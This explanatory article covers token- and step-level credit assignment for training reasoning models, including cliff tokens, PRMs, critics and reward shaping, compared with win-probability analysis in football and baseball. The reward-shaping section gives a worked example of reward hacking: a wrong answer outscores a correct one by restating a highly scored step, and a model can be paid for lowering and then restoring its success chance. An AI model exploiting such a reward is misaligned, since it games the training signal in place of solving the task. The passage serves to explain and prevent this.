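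Many rejected tokens weren't mistakes. In one algebra problem, multiplying both sides by each denominator in turn was as valid as cross-multiplying, but this model succeeded more often when it cross-multiplied. The credit therefore depends on what works for a particular policy. Similarly, a football team with a poor kicker might rightly value a long field-goal attempt below the league average.

Training on about 250,000 examples, nearly all of them pivotal-token pairs, raised Phi-4's score on the MATH benchmark from 77.1% to 80.5%. Ordinary DPO on whole answers raised it to only 77.6%. The gap was smaller on graduate-level science questions, where pivotal-token training raised the score from 47.3% to 53.6% and ordinary DPO raised it to 52.4%. The two sets of training pairs differed in size and subject, so the comparison shows that pivotal pairs were useful but doesn't isolate the benefit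 of choosing the right tokens.

### Cliff tokens and their threshold

A fixed threshold does not account for how noisy the estimates are. In *Cliff Tokens*, Ko, Lee and colleagues (2026) used a threshold that adapts to the noise, and they checked every token instead of searching by segments. They tested seven models from the Qwen, Llama and Gemma families, with between 0.6 billion and 8 billion parameters, on 230 mathematics problems. These were 100 grade-school problems from GSM1K, 100 competition problems from MATH500 and all 30 problems from AIME 2025. Each model answered each problem once, for 1,610 answers in all.

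The researchers ran 64 rollouts after each token, stopping early if it looked like the answer could no longer be corrected. An answer of $T$ tokens requires generating about $64T^2/2$ tokens, or 32 million for an answer of 1,000. The whole study took 4,047 hours on A100 graphics processors.

A token counts as a cliff if the estimated chance of success falls by more than

$$0.1 + 1.645 \times \text{SE}, \qquad \text{SE} = \sqrt{\frac{\hat{p}_{t-1}(1-\hat{p}_{t-1})}{64} + \frac{\hat{p}_t(1-\hat{p}_t)}{64}}$$

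where $\hat{p}_{t-1}$ and $\hat{p}_t$ are the estimates before and after the token, and SE is the standard error of their difference. The 0.1 excludes drops too small to matter. The second term is the margin for a one-sided test at the 95% level, and it is widest when the estimates are near 0.5.

In one answer to an AIME problem, the estimate fell from 0.69 to 0.34 at a single token. The standard error is

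$$\sqrt{\frac{0.69 \times 0.31}{64} + \frac{0.34 \times 0.66}{64}} \approx 0.083$$

so the threshold is 0.1 + 1.645 × 0.083, or about 0.24. The drop of 0.35 exceeds it, so the token is a cliff. A later token lowered the estimate from 0.44 to 0.16, which also counts. The model had also miscalculated a value as 443, but neither cliff was at that error. It then wrote "But wait", began to correct its arithmetic, and the chance of success rose to 0.80. The final answer was right.

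Ko and colleagues found 709 cliffs in 358 answers, and 32.4% of those answers still ended correctly. To test whether cliffs cause failures, they took wrong answers that contained a cliff and restarted them just before and just after the first one. For Llama-3.1-8B on GSM1K, a single new attempt succeeded 60% of the time when restarted before the cliff and 23% when restarted after it. With 64 attempts per answer, every answer succeeded at least once when restarted before the cliff, and 86% did when restarted after it.

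The restarts used new rollouts, so the 37-point gap measures the same tokens' WPA again, without the luck that may have helped select them. The gap comes from only 21 answers, but its 95% interval is 23 to 50 points. Other gaps were much less clear. Qwen3-4B's success rates on the same benchmark were 38% and 36%, from four answers.

The researchers sorted the cliffs into three types by how likely the model was to write the token:

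- A *deterministic* cliff is a token with a probability above 99%.
- An *uncertain* cliff is the model's first choice, but with less confidence.
- A *sampled-off* cliff is a token that wasn't the first choice and came up by chance.

For Llama-3.1-8B, sampled-off tokens made up 4.8% of all tokens but 52.8% of cliffs, which suggests that unlucky sampling causes many of this model's failures.

Deterministic cliffs are hard to take at face value. The state value before a token is the average of the values after every possible token, weighted by their probabilities. If the model writes a token with probability $\pi$, then

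$$V_{\text{before}} - V_{\text{after}} = (1-\pi)(V_{\text{other}} - V_{\text{after}}) \le 1-\pi$$

where $V_{\text{other}}$ is the average value after the alternatives. With $\pi$ above 0.99, the true drop must be smaller than 0.01, yet the threshold never accepts a drop below 0.18. An action that the policy almost always takes can't be much worse than the policy's average action. The measured drops at these tokens must therefore be almost entirely noise, from the rollouts or from the restarting itself. By the paper's own percentages, they account for 207 of the 709 cliffs.

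False alarms on this scale are plausible because the study tested so many tokens. If the true chance of success stays at 0.5, two sets of 64 rollouts will differ enough to register a cliff at about one token in 300. Ko and colleagues treat deterministic cliffs as real and note that a small and a large Qwen model nearly always choose the same token at these points, but the models would also agree if the tokens were obvious continuations.

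The training results fit the suspicion fairly well. The researchers found cliffs in answers to GSM8K, a set of grade-school problems, and used DPO to make each cliff token less likely than a safer alternative. These are the accuracies, in per cent, after training on each type:

| Model | Test | Before training | Deterministic | Uncertain | Sampled-off |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | GSM8K | 82.2 | 82.1 | 84.6 | 83.1 |
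| | MATH500 | 48.1 | 48.5 | 50.8 | 49.1 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | GSM8K | 39.3 | 41.5 | 44.5 | 45.6 |
| | MATH500 | 25.4 | 26.6 | 27.9 | 29.6 |
| Qwen3-0.6B | GSM8K | 61.5 | 63.7 | 66.8 | 66.8 |
| | MATH500 | 51.6 | 51.9 | 53.7 | 54.9 |

Deterministic cliffs helped least, but they also supplied the fewest training tokens. When Ko and colleagues cut all three sets to the same size, the other two types still did slightly better for Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-0.6B. For Llama-3.2-1B, the deterministic set did best on GSM8K, with 41.5% against 40.7% and 40.2% for the other two. Much of the difference in the table therefore comes from the amount of data. Both small models also gained about two points on GSM8K from the deterministic set, so part of the benefit may not depend much on finding the right token.

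### When step rewards leave the best policy unchanged

Developers can also add step scores to the reward itself. This is riskier, because the answer with the highest total may no longer be the right one. In 1999 Andrew Ng, Daishi Harada and Stuart Russell proved that one kind of extra reward avoids the problem. In potential-based shaping, each step earns the change in some function $\Phi$ of the state, called the potential. Without discounting, the extra rewards for an answer of $T$ steps add up to

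$$\sum_{t=0}^{T-1}\left[\Phi(s_{t+1}) - \Phi(s_t)\right] = \Phi(s_T) - \Phi(s_0)$$

This is the same telescoping sum that makes a team's WPA add up to the result. The starting potential $\Phi(s_0)$ depends only on the question. If the developer sets the potential of every finished answer to zero, all answers to a question receive the same total bonus, so the bonus doesn't change which policy is best.

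An inaccurate potential can slow learning, but it can't make a wrong answer worth more than a right one. The bonuses from step $t$ onwards add up to $-\Phi(s_t)$, so they act as a baseline.

A PRM's score can serve as a potential because it depends only on the question and the text so far. The guarantee no longer holds if the developer rewards the scores themselves instead of their changes. Suppose a PRM scores the four steps of a correct notebook answer at 0.85, 0.95, 0.98 and 1.00. With another 1 for the correct result, the answer's total reward is 4.78. Another answer reaches "9 packs", restates it five times at 0.95 each, and then makes the usual mistake, scoring 0.10 and 0. Its total is 0.85 + 6 × 0.95 + 0.10 = 6.65, so the wrong answer earns more. If the developer rewarded changes, each restatement would earn nothing.

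Rewarding changes doesn't always preserve the guarantee. If the developer keeps the PRM's rating of the finished answer as the final potential, that rating remains in the total reward. Training can then favour convincing wrong answers over unconvincing ones, particularly on questions the model seldom gets right. The guarantee is also lost if the developer rewards progress but ignores setbacks. A model could then lower its chance of success from 0.95 to 0.10 without penalty and earn 0.85 for raising it back.

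### Adding credits or finding the weakest link

Some PRMs learn from final results alone, with neither human step labels nor rollouts from intermediate steps. ImplicitPRM trains a language model so that the logarithm of a ratio predicts whether a whole answer is correct. The ratio compares the probability that the trained model gives the answer with the probability that a fixed reference model gives it. The probability of a text is the product of its tokens' probabilities, so the logarithm splits into a sum with one term per token:

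$$\log\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)} = \sum_t \log\frac{\pi(y_t \mid y_{<t})}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_t \mid y_{<t})}$$

Each term becomes that token's score. Training checks only the sum, so, as with WPA, the scores could be badly misplaced within an answer.

Jia and colleagues object that a sum is the wrong model for reasoning. A proof with nine sound steps and one false one is a failed proof. They propose "weakest link" credit, under which an answer is correct only if every step is. Their PRM estimates the probability $p_t$ that the answer contains an error by the end of step $t$, and a weighted average turns these estimates into one prediction for the whole answer:

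$$\hat{p} = \sum_t w_t p_t, \qquad w_t = \frac{e^{p_t/\alpha}}{\sum_j e^{p_j/\alpha}}$$

Steps that look more suspicious get more weight, and the setting $\alpha$ controls how much more. If the estimates for the four notebook steps are 0.05, 0.05, 0.95 and 0.95, the plain average is 0.50. The weighted average is 0.69 with $\alpha = 1$ and 0.94 with $\alpha = 0.2$.

Taking the single highest estimate would follow the principle more literally, but when the researchers tried it, the PRM soon learned to evaluate only the finished answer and gave meaningless scores to everything before it. Spreading some weight over every step prevents this.

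They tested the method on ProcessBench, which asks a PRM to find the first error in a solution or to recognise that there is none. The score combines accuracy on flawed and flawless solutions. These are the results for three PRMs that started from the same 7-billion-parameter model:

| Training method | GSM8K | MATH | OlympiadBench | Omni-MATH | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Math-Shepherd (hard rollout labels) | 59.2 | 31.1 | 12.7 | 8.1 | 27.8 |
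| ImplicitPRM (scores that add up) | 45.2 | 36.3 | 23.5 | 25.1 | 32.5 |
| Weakest link | 65.7 | 48.7 | 26.2 | 19.9 | 40.2 |

The lead is narrower than it looks in the table, since PQM, which learns to rank steps, averaged 38.1. Jia and colleagues also chose $\alpha$ using the benchmark's MATH problems. More fundamentally, ProcessBench scores how well a model finds the first incorrect step, which is what their method aims to do, whereas rollout labels measure the chance of recovery. When they used the PRMs to pick the best of several answers, the weakest-link method averaged 55.2% and Math-Shepherd 53.8%. They didn't train a policy with either.

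The two kinds of credit disagree most clearly about repaired mistakes. The AIME answer with the miscalculated 443 ended correctly. Additive credit can penalise the damage and reward the repair. The weakest-link rule has to call the answer flawed because of the error, while its training label calls it flawless because of the result. Jia and colleagues admit that correct answers with faulty reasoning break their assumption, and they handle self-correction separately from the main method. Their rule suits proofs, where an uncorrected error is fatal, better than it suits long exploratory answers. (Min-form credit applies a similar rule when training the policy.)

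### Replacing a step

Every method based on the change in value has trouble with problems that the model nearly always fails. If the chance of success is close to zero throughout, no step can lower it much, and a serious error gets almost no blame. Yang and colleagues studied 334 competition problems that Qwen3-4B-Instruct had failed in all 128 attempts. They had the same model compare one of its failed attempts with a reference solution, identify the first wrong step, and write a replacement for it. They then ran 32 rollouts from several starting points:

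| Starting point | Success rate | Problems solved at least once |
|---|---|---|
| Just after the wrong step | 0.0713% | 29 |
| Just before the wrong step | 0.0726% | 31 |
| After a replacement written without the reference solution | 0.171% | 47 |
| After a replacement written with the reference solution | 1.56% | 80 |

Measured by the usual subtraction, the wrong step lowered the model's success rate by about a thousandth of a percentage point. Removing it hardly helped, because the model would probably have made the same mistake or another one. Replacing it raised the success rate about 22-fold. Yang and colleagues discarded replacements that contained the final answer, but the third row shows that most of the improvement still depended on seeing the solution.

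Zhang notes that the credit an action receives depends on the alternative it is compared with. VinePPO compares a step with what the policy would usually do, while *InT* compares it with a correction informed by the solution.

Yang and colleagues kept only the replacements that led to at least one success, which left 1,076 of about 4,500 problems. They trained the model to reproduce the correct steps before the error, followed by the replacement, and then applied GRPO. The first stage worked less well when the training text also included the rest of the corrected answer. In a test on 235 problems, the model solved 202 at least once when trained without the rest of the answer and 111 when trained with it. They suspect that copying complete solutions makes the model less likely to try others.

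The final model scored 25.6% on 40 problems from IMO-AnswerBench, an olympiad-level benchmark, up from 11.7%. GRPO alone reached 23.5%, so the replacements added only about two points. They added 3.3 points on problems from a November 2025 student competition and 5.5 on Apex Shortlist, another hard set, where the model had eight attempts at each problem. Training on the reference solutions before GRPO led to lower scores than GRPO alone on all of these tests, which suggests that the model learns more easily from a short correction in its own words than from a complete solution by someone else.

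## How precise are estimates of a play's or a step's value?

Most football win-probability models learn from past plays, each labeled with the final result of its game. A game with 56 first-down plays therefore adds 56 rows to the data but only one result. If a lucky bounce in the last minute decided the game, all 56 labels reflect that bounce.

Brill, Yurko and Wyner (2025), in *Exploring the difficulty of estimating win probability*, measured how much this matters. A typical data set for American football holds 229,635 first-down plays, but they come from only 4,101 games over 16 years. Nobody knows the true win probability for any of those plays, so the researchers invented a simpler game where they could calculate it.

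### Random walk football

The field has five positions, numbered 0 to 4, and the ball starts at 2. Each play moves it one position left or right with equal probability. Team one scores a point when the ball reaches 0, and team two scores a point when it reaches 4. After either score, the ball returns to 2. After 56 plays, about the number of first downs in a real game, the team with more points wins. A coin flip settles a tie.

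Dynamic programming gives the exact win probability by working backwards from the end. After the last play, team one's chance is 1 if it leads, 0 if it trails and 1/2 if the score is level. Before any earlier play, its chance is the average of the chances in the two states that the play can produce:

$$WP(t, x, s) = \tfrac{1}{2}\,WP(t+1, x-1, s) + \tfrac{1}{2}\,WP(t+1, x+1, s)$$

Here $t$ is the number of the play, $x$ the ball's position and $s$ team one's lead. If the move produces a score, $s$ changes by one and $x$ goes back to 2.

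Suppose team one leads by a point with one play left and the ball at 3. Team two scores half the time and forces a coin flip, so team one's chance of winning is 0.75. With two plays left and the ball at 2, the next play is equally likely to lead to that state or to one in which team one can't lose, so team one's chance is (0.75 + 1)/2 = 0.875.

Brill and colleagues simulated 4,101 games, fitted a model to the results and compared its estimates with the true values. They used XGBoost, a learning algorithm that combines many small decision trees and is common in football analysis. They then fitted the same model to plays that each came from a separate game. The effective sample size is the amount of this independent data that gives the same accuracy:

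| Games, with all 56 plays kept | Equivalent in independent data | Share |
|---|---|---|
| 2,050 | 645 | 31% |
| 4,101 | 2,291 | 56% |
| 8,202 | 6,911 | 84% |

The middle row means that 4,101 whole games were worth about 128,000 plays, each from a different game (2,291 × 56). The extra plays from a game are useful because they show the model more of the possible states, and keeping all 56 worked much better than keeping one at random. But an analyst who treats them as 56 independent results will be overconfident.

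In the top row, halving the number of games removed 72% of the effective data. This matters to analysts who drop old seasons because the sport has changed.

These percentages are approximate because Brill and colleagues read them off curves fitted to the simulated errors. Also, their formula for squared bias gives each model's entire squared error, so adding the variance to it counts some of the error twice. They expect the share to be lower in real football, which has far more possible states.

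The estimates were least accurate early in the game. Large early leads are rare, so the model has few examples to learn from, and an early state is less closely related to the final result.

### Resampling plays or games

Analysts often measure uncertainty with a bootstrap. They draw a new data set at random from the old one, allowing repeats, refit the model, and do this many times. The middle 90% of the resulting estimates forms a 90% interval. Brill and colleagues tried three ways of drawing the data, with 101 refits each, and counted how often the interval contained the true win probability:

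| What the analyst draws | Intervals containing the truth | Average width (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| Single plays | 60% | 2.7 |
| Whole games | 71% | 3.6 |
| Games, then plays within each game | 76% | 4.2 |
| Games, then plays, using 35% as many games | 90% | 6.3 |

Drawing single plays is misleading because it hardly changes the set of game results. The chance that a particular game loses all 56 of its plays is about $e^{-56}$, so practically every game appears in every new data set with roughly its usual weight. The refitted models give similar estimates because they are all fitted to the same 4,101 results. Drawing whole games leaves out about 37% of them each time, so the variation among the refitted models shows how much the estimates depend on which games happened to be played.

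Even that was not enough. The researchers suspect that any bootstrap explores too little because it only reuses old observations. They reached 90% only by drawing far fewer games than the data contained, and they could choose the right fraction only because they knew the true values. For real data, they suggest choosing the fraction on a highly realistic simulator. One of their contacts needed eight months to build one.

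A width of 6.3 points is large compared with the effect of a single play. In a game that starts at 50%, the squared changes in the true win probability add up to at most 0.25 on average, so a typical play in a 56-play game moves it by six or seven points. Neighbouring states often have similar errors, which partly cancel in the subtraction, so the uncertainty in a play's credit isn't itself 6.3 points. Still, an analyst should be slow to say whether a play with an estimated credit of +0.01 helped or hurt.

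### One outcome per attempt

Language models have the same problem when a scorer learns from final answers alone. *Better Process Supervision with Bi-directional Rewarding Signals* (2025) describes one such method, which copies the final answer's label onto every intermediate step. A 1,000-token attempt then provides up to 1,000 training examples but only one result. The examples overlap more than in football, because each partial answer contains all the earlier ones. Jia and colleagues point out that the last partial answer is enough to determine the label.

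*Mastering the game of Go with deep neural networks and tree search* (Silver, Huang and colleagues, 2016) describes this problem in AlphaGo, DeepMind's program for playing the board game Go. The researchers first trained a network to predict the winner from every position in a collection of human games. Because successive positions differ by a single stone and share a result, the network memorised the results. Its mean squared error was 0.19 on the training games and 0.37 on new ones. The researchers then had the program play itself and trained the network on 30 million positions, each from a different game. This almost eliminated the gap, with errors of 0.226 on the training positions and 0.234 on new ones.

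That solution requires unlimited games, and it isn't always necessary. According to *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026), the later AlphaGo Zero again trained on every position, labeling each one with the result of its game.

For language models trained with Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), the value network is called the critic. *Hista and Numca* (Chen, Dong and colleagues, 2026) tested critics on about 5,000 partial answers to 1,000 mathematics problems, comparing each estimate with the success rate of 20 rollouts from the same point. The critic was off by an average of 0.161 on problems it hadn't seen, compared with 0.164 for GRPO's baseline, the group average. The critic had learned roughly how hard each problem was but little about how each attempt was going.

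Part of both errors comes from the rollouts used to measure them. When the true chance of success is 0.5, the success rate of 20 rollouts misses it by about 0.09 on average, so even a perfect critic would appear to make mistakes. This noise makes the two methods look more alike than they are, but it can't explain why the critic's estimates clustered so tightly around the group average.

Language model critics don't seem to be worst at the start, as football estimates are. *Token-Level Credit Assignment via In-Context Value Learning* (Manvi, Hong and colleagues, 2026) measured a standard critic's squared error in each third of an attempt and found 0.17 in the first, 0.29 in the middle and 0.05 in the last. Always guessing 0.5 would give a squared error of at most 0.25, so in the middle third the critic did worse than constant guessing. The test covered only 16 attempts, with 8 rollouts at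 each point. A Sudoku example in *Le Critique* (2026) helps explain the low error at the end. When the grid is nearly full, the critic only has to check it, but earlier it has to allow for many possible completions.

A scorer can still learn about individual steps from shared labels by comparing attempts that go wrong in different places. *Backpropagating Verifier Rewards Through Continuous Flow Language Models* (2026) describes a critic that scores every token position but learned from one reward per answer. When the researchers corrupted a single token in a correct solution, the score fell most at that position much more often than chance would predict. They still distinguish this sensitivity from reliable credit for each token.

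Nobody appears to have calculated an effective sample size for a PRM. The 56% from random walk football doesn't apply to PRMs, because that figure depends on the number of games, the length of each game and the learning algorithm. A developer who wants an interval for a PRM's accuracy can still follow the advice about resampling, but should resample whole questions and keep all the attempts at each one, because attempts at the same question share its difficulty.

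### Fresh rollouts at every step

The problem is much smaller when developers run new rollouts from each step, as *Math-Shepherd* and VinePPO do, because each label then rests on its own set of results. The remaining noise comes from the small number of rollouts. By the formula in Ko and colleagues' cliff-token threshold, a step's credit has a standard error of about 0.18 when each estimate uses 16 rollouts and the chance of success is near 0.5, so a real improvement of 0.1 would often look like a setback. Reducing the standard error to 0.03 takes about 550 rollouts at each point, close to the 529 that Abdin and colleagues used in their GPT-4o example.

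Credits for neighbouring steps also share a value estimate. If the rollouts after step 2 happen to go well, step 2 gets too much credit and step 3 gets too little, by the same amount. A step that looks very good followed by one that looks very bad may therefore be the result of one lucky batch of rollouts.

Li, Huang and colleagues (2026) object in *Process Rewards with Learned Reliability* that PRM training usually treats 8 successes in 16 as if the true chance were exactly 0.5. Their PRM instead learns from the counts and predicts both the chance of success and how closely the observed success rate should match it. When they used it to choose the best of 16 answers, penalising answers with many uncertain steps, average accuracy over four benchmarks was 1.3 to 3.4 percentage points higher than with a standard PRM.

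More rollouts can't fix every error, because the labels also depend on the completer's ability. *SCAN* (2025) points out that a weak completer can fail after a correct step. Hard estimation errs in the opposite direction by labeling a step "good" after even one success, and *Training Data Efficiency in Multimodal Process Reward Models* (2026) finds that "good" labels based on very few successes harm training.

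### Learning from what happens next

For football, Brill and colleagues suggest models built from transitions between plays. The analyst estimates how likely each state is to lead to each of the others, then simulates games to get win probabilities. This avoids the problem of plays in the same game sharing one result, because each play provides its own observation of what happened next. In random walk football, an analyst who knew the rules but not the odds could estimate the chance of a move to the left from all 229,656 simulated plays, with a standard error of about 0.1 percentage points. The analyst could then calculate every win probability using dynamic programming.

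The drawback is that the simulation's estimates will be biased if its list of states is incomplete or its assumptions about how teams move between them are wrong. For example, if the states leave out the clock, the estimates won't reflect that teams play differently when they have a late lead.

Temporal-difference learning, which Richard Sutton proposed in 1988, fits each state's value to the estimated value of the next state plus any reward on the way, whereas Monte Carlo estimation fits it to the final result. With a fixed list of states, temporal-difference learning gives the same values as a transition model built from the raw frequencies.

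Cheikhi and Russo (2023), in *On the Statistical Benefits of Temporal Difference Learning*, explain the gain with an online shop that tests 100 page designs, all leading to one checkout page. Suppose 1,000 people see each design, 5% of them go to the checkout and 10% of those buy. (These numbers are invented.) Each design produces about five sales, so an estimate of its sales rate from those sales alone has a standard error of about 45% of its value. If the shop instead multiplies each design's click rate, based on 50 clicks, by the checkout's sales rate, based on 5,000 visits from all the designs, the standard error falls to about 14%. But if some designs attract people who are less likely to buy, the shared checkout rate is wrong for those designs and the estimate is biased.

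How much temporal-difference learning improves an estimate depends on how often different paths reach the same state. In one simulated process with 120 stages and five states per stage, it reduced the mean squared error of a state's value about fivefold. It reduced the error of the difference between two states' values, which is what credit measures, by up to a hundredfold. Once two paths meet, they have the same future, so any error in that future's estimated value cancels out of the difference.

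If a language model's state is all the text written so far, each state can be reached by only one path. Cheikhi and Russo show that temporal-difference learning then gives the same estimates as Monte Carlo. Any advantage over Monte Carlo has to come from a network that treats different texts as similar, which can also bias the estimates.

Chen and colleagues' method, Numca, treats two attempts at a problem as being in the same state if they have written the same numbers so far, and averages their final scores. In the notebook problem, all attempts that had correctly reached 72 notebooks by the same calculation could share one estimate. Numca reduced the average error on mathematics from 0.164 to 0.136. On science questions, where numbers are less informative, its error was 0.217, compared with 0.215 for the group average.

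PPO has a setting, λ, that controls how much training relies on the critic's value estimates. *Exploiting Tree Structure for Credit Assignment in RL Training of LLMs* (2025) describes the two extremes. At λ = 1, a token's credit is the final reward minus the estimated value before that token, which is unbiased but noisy. At λ = 0, the credit is the change in estimated value, the same calculation as win probability added, which has the least variance and the most bias.

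Manvi and colleagues show how much the choice depends on the critic. They gave their critic extra information: other attempts at the same problem, with their scores. They then trained a model with 1.7 billion parameters on 1,024 attempts and tested it on AIME 2025:

| Critic | Accuracy with λ = 0.99 | Accuracy with λ = 0 |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 17.3% | 11.5% |
| Sees other scored attempts | 16.6% | 29.3% |

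The model scored 9.5% before training and 19.0% after GRPO. With λ near 1, the better critic made no real difference, because the final reward dominated. With λ = 0, the weak critic removed most of the gain from training, and the good one more than doubled it. The result comes from one small model and a fixed critic, so it may not hold in longer training, where the policy changes.

The critic's input must exclude the attempt it is scoring. When the input included that attempt and its reward, the critic predicted the reward perfectly at every token, and its values did not correlate with those of the good critic. A football model given the final score would likewise put the winner's chance at 100% from the kick-off, so no play would get any credit.

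Smooth scores are weaker evidence of a good scorer, because a scorer that ignored the steps would give even smoother ones. *TDRM* (2025) trains a PRM by temporal-difference learning and reports that its scores show smaller, steadier changes between steps than an ordinary PRM's.

### Noise from restarting an answer

Researchers who use rollouts usually assume that re-feeding an unfinished answer returns the model to exactly the same state. *Re-feeding Is Not Replaying* (Matteson, 2026) tested that assumption. While a model writes, it stores intermediate results for each token. When it reads the same text as a prompt, it recalculates them, and the hardware may add the numbers in a different order. Rounding then changes the next-token probabilities slightly.

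Matteson had models answer grade-school mathematics problems and chose tokens where the model's top two options were close. The credit for a token was the success rate of $K$ continuations after it, minus the success rate of $K$ continuations after the best alternative. Matteson estimated each credit three times with the same random seeds:

1. Continuing from the stored results of the original answer.
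2. Repeating that run exactly.
3. Clearing the stored results and re-feeding the text.

The second run provides what Matteson calls a replica floor, the disagreement that appears even when nothing has deliberately changed. Two runs disagree if one finds a token helpful and the other finds it harmful or neutral. The figures leave out tokens with zero credit in all three runs. For Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, these are the rates of disagreement with the first run:

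| Continuations per option ($K$) | After re-feeding | After an exact repeat |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 33.8% | 15.1% |
| 8 | 35.7% | 10.4% |
| 16 | 36.8% | 23.0% |
| 4, with batch-invariant software | 0% | 0% |

Across six configurations and three models, re-feeding added 14 to 28 percentage points to the floor. Batch-invariant software, which keeps the order of calculations fixed, removed all disagreement at the 395 tokens tested, so rounding caused the disagreement, at least in that configuration.

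Most of the disagreements were changes between zero and a small positive or negative credit. In the first row, re-feeding switched a token's credit between positive and negative in only 3.9% of cases, compared with 1.1% for an exact repeat. The errors also averaged about zero, so they largely cancel out in methods that average over many tokens, but they have more effect on methods that pick out individual tokens. When Matteson selected tokens with a credit of at least 0.5 in either direction, 68% of the tokens chosen in either the first run or the re-fed run were chosen in both, compared with 84% for the exact repeat.

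This noise probably doesn't add much to the sampling error described earlier. The three runs shared their random seeds, so their continuations matched until rounding differences made them diverge. With new seeds, the continuations would differ even after a perfect restart. Four or eight continuations are therefore too few to tell whether a small credit is positive or negative, however carefully the developer restores the state.

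The study also shows that treating tokens as independent can overstate the evidence. In the first row, doing so gives a test statistic of 8.6 for the effect of re-feeding. Clustering the tokens by problem lowers it to 5.5, which is still strong. Matteson used only grade-school problems and close decisions, and never compared two re-fed runs with each other. Matteson also develops a tool for saving model states, though the paper recommends the batch-invariant software, written by others.

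### A test bed with known step values

Chen and colleagues had to judge critics against noisy rollouts, which a reasoning task with known step values would avoid. *Process Reward Models Meet Planning* (2026) comes fairly close to such a task. It uses formal planning problems to label steps by rule, but the labels don't give a policy's exact chance of success. The design proposed below is modelled on random walk football.

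A program writes out a running total of ten numbers, one addition per step. If the total is right so far, the program makes a slip with probability 0.05. If it is wrong, the program notices and corrects it with probability 0.10. The attempt succeeds if the final total is right. With $n$ steps left, the exact values are

$$V_{\text{right}}(n) = \tfrac{2}{3} + \tfrac{1}{3}(0.85)^n \qquad\qquad V_{\text{wrong}}(n) = \tfrac{2}{3} - \tfrac{2}{3}(0.85)^n$$

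A slip at the first step lowers the chance of success from 0.73 to 0.51, so its true credit is −0.22. The same slip at the last step lowers it from 0.95 to 0, because there is no time left to correct it.

Developers could then train one PRM on whole attempts with one label each, another on the same number of steps from separate attempts, a third on fresh rollouts, and a fourth by temporal-difference learning. Comparing each PRM's estimates with the exact values would give an effective sample size for step rewards. It would also show whether errors are largest early, midway or late in an attempt, and how often intervals from resampling steps, attempts or questions contain the exact value.

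A second version could use a real language model in place of the program. If the model had to choose one of four permitted tokens at each of eight steps, there would be 65,536 possible answers and 21,845 unfinished ones. A developer could record the model's probabilities for every unfinished answer and calculate the exact values by working backwards, as in random walk football.

Neither version could show that a scorer works on long proofs or software repairs, where mistakes are more varied and harder to recognise. A PRM might learn only to check sums. Accurate values under a fixed policy also wouldn't show that training on them helps, or that they would stay accurate as the policy changed. Developers would learn more from a failure than from a success, because a method that can't value the steps of a ten-number sum is unlikely to do better on a task with 100 turns.

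## Should actions at decisive moments count for more?

The best relief pitchers in baseball can finish a season with as much win probability added (WPA) as starting pitchers, although they pitch far fewer innings. Baseball Reference attributes this to the tense innings they pitch in. Managers save them for close games, where each out has a larger effect on the chance of winning. Whether they deserve the extra credit depends on how the credit will be used.

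The *leverage index*, which the baseball analyst Tom Tango developed, measures how much is at stake in a play. It averages the size of the possible changes in win probability, weighted by how likely each one is, and divides by the same average over all plays:

$$LI(s) = \frac{E\big[\,|W_{\text{after}} - W_{\text{before}}|\;\big|\;s\,\big]}{\text{average over all plays}}$$

An average play therefore has a leverage of 1, and the most tense plays reach about 10. Baseball Reference calls plays above 1.5 high leverage (about a fifth of plays) and plays below 0.7 low leverage (about two-fifths).

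Suppose the home team hits a home run with two out and nobody on base in a tied game, either in the first inning or in the ninth. The table compares three ways to value it. The run value is the average number of runs a home run adds across all situations, roughly 1.4. The win probabilities and leverages are invented but realistic.

| | First inning | Ninth inning |
|---|---|---|
| Average run value | 1.4 | 1.4 |
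| Chance of winning, before and after | 0.50, 0.60 | 0.54, 1.00 |
| WPA | +0.10 | +0.46 |
| Leverage index | 0.4 | 1.4 |
| WPA divided by leverage | 0.25 | 0.33 |

The two home runs have the same run value, but the later one has more than four times the WPA. Dividing WPA by leverage removes most of the difference but not all, because what counts as a good result still depends on the situation. The Hardball Times gives an example from Mike Trout's 2013 season. His biggest hit by WPA was a run-scoring single in the eighth inning of a tied game. After dividing by leverage, his biggest hit was a first-inning home run with two out and nobody on base, when no other hit would have helped nearly as much.

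Dividing by leverage doesn't work when almost nothing is at stake. In 2008, 1.4% of plays had a leverage that rounded to zero, so Baseball Reference uses an artificial value for plays with very low leverage.

The case for weighting actions by leverage is that it describes what decided a game. In 2012, teams that got an out at a leverage between 1.5 and 2 went on to win 60% of the time, compared with 76% for outs at a leverage above 5. The case against it is that players don't choose most of their moments, since the batting order determines when a batter comes up and the manager decides when a reliever pitches.

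A few moments can dominate the total. The Baltimore Orioles' relievers had a combined WPA of 13.9 in 2012, the best on record at the time, and 0.42 in 2013. Three bad outings by one pitcher, Jim Johnson, lost the team about 2.6 wins in 2013. Weighting by leverage also reduces the effective sample size. If a batter had 600 turns, 40% with a leverage of 0.35, 40% with 1.05 and 20% with 2.2, the leverage-weighted average would be about as precise as an unweighted average of 410 turns.

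### Does clutch performance repeat?

Weighting by leverage would make more sense as a measure of ability if some players reliably did better under pressure. Baseball analysts call this clutch hitting and test for it by checking whether one season's clutch hitters are clutch again the next. *Do Clutch Hitters Exist?* (Cramer, 1977) reported the first well-known test, which used 122 players from 1969 and 1970 and found no meaningful relationship between the two seasons.

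Cramer and Palmer (2008), in *Clutch Hitting Revisited*, repeated the analysis with fifty years of records. They defined a batter's clutch performance as how much more he raised his team's chances of winning than his ordinary batting statistics would predict. Among 895 batters in consecutive seasons, clutch performance in one season explained only 0.2% of the variation in the next (a correlation of about 0.04 in absolute value), compared with 43% for OPS, a standard measure of overall batting.

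*Clutch Hitting and the Cramer Test* (Birnbaum, 2008) compared players' batting averages in late, close situations with their averages at other times. For 137 players, the correlation between this difference in 1974 and in 1975 was 0.0155. Pooling 14 pairs of seasons gave 2,057 comparisons and still showed no significant relationship.

A low correlation can also mean that the measure is mostly noise. The analyst Bill James made this objection and defended it in *Mapping the Fog*, published by the Society for American Baseball Research. Birnbaum's study set a minimum of 50 at-bats. Over that many at-bats, luck alone gives a .260 hitter's average a standard error of about 62 points (0.062). If players' true clutch ability had a standard deviation of 10 points, the expected correlation between seasons would be only about 0.03.

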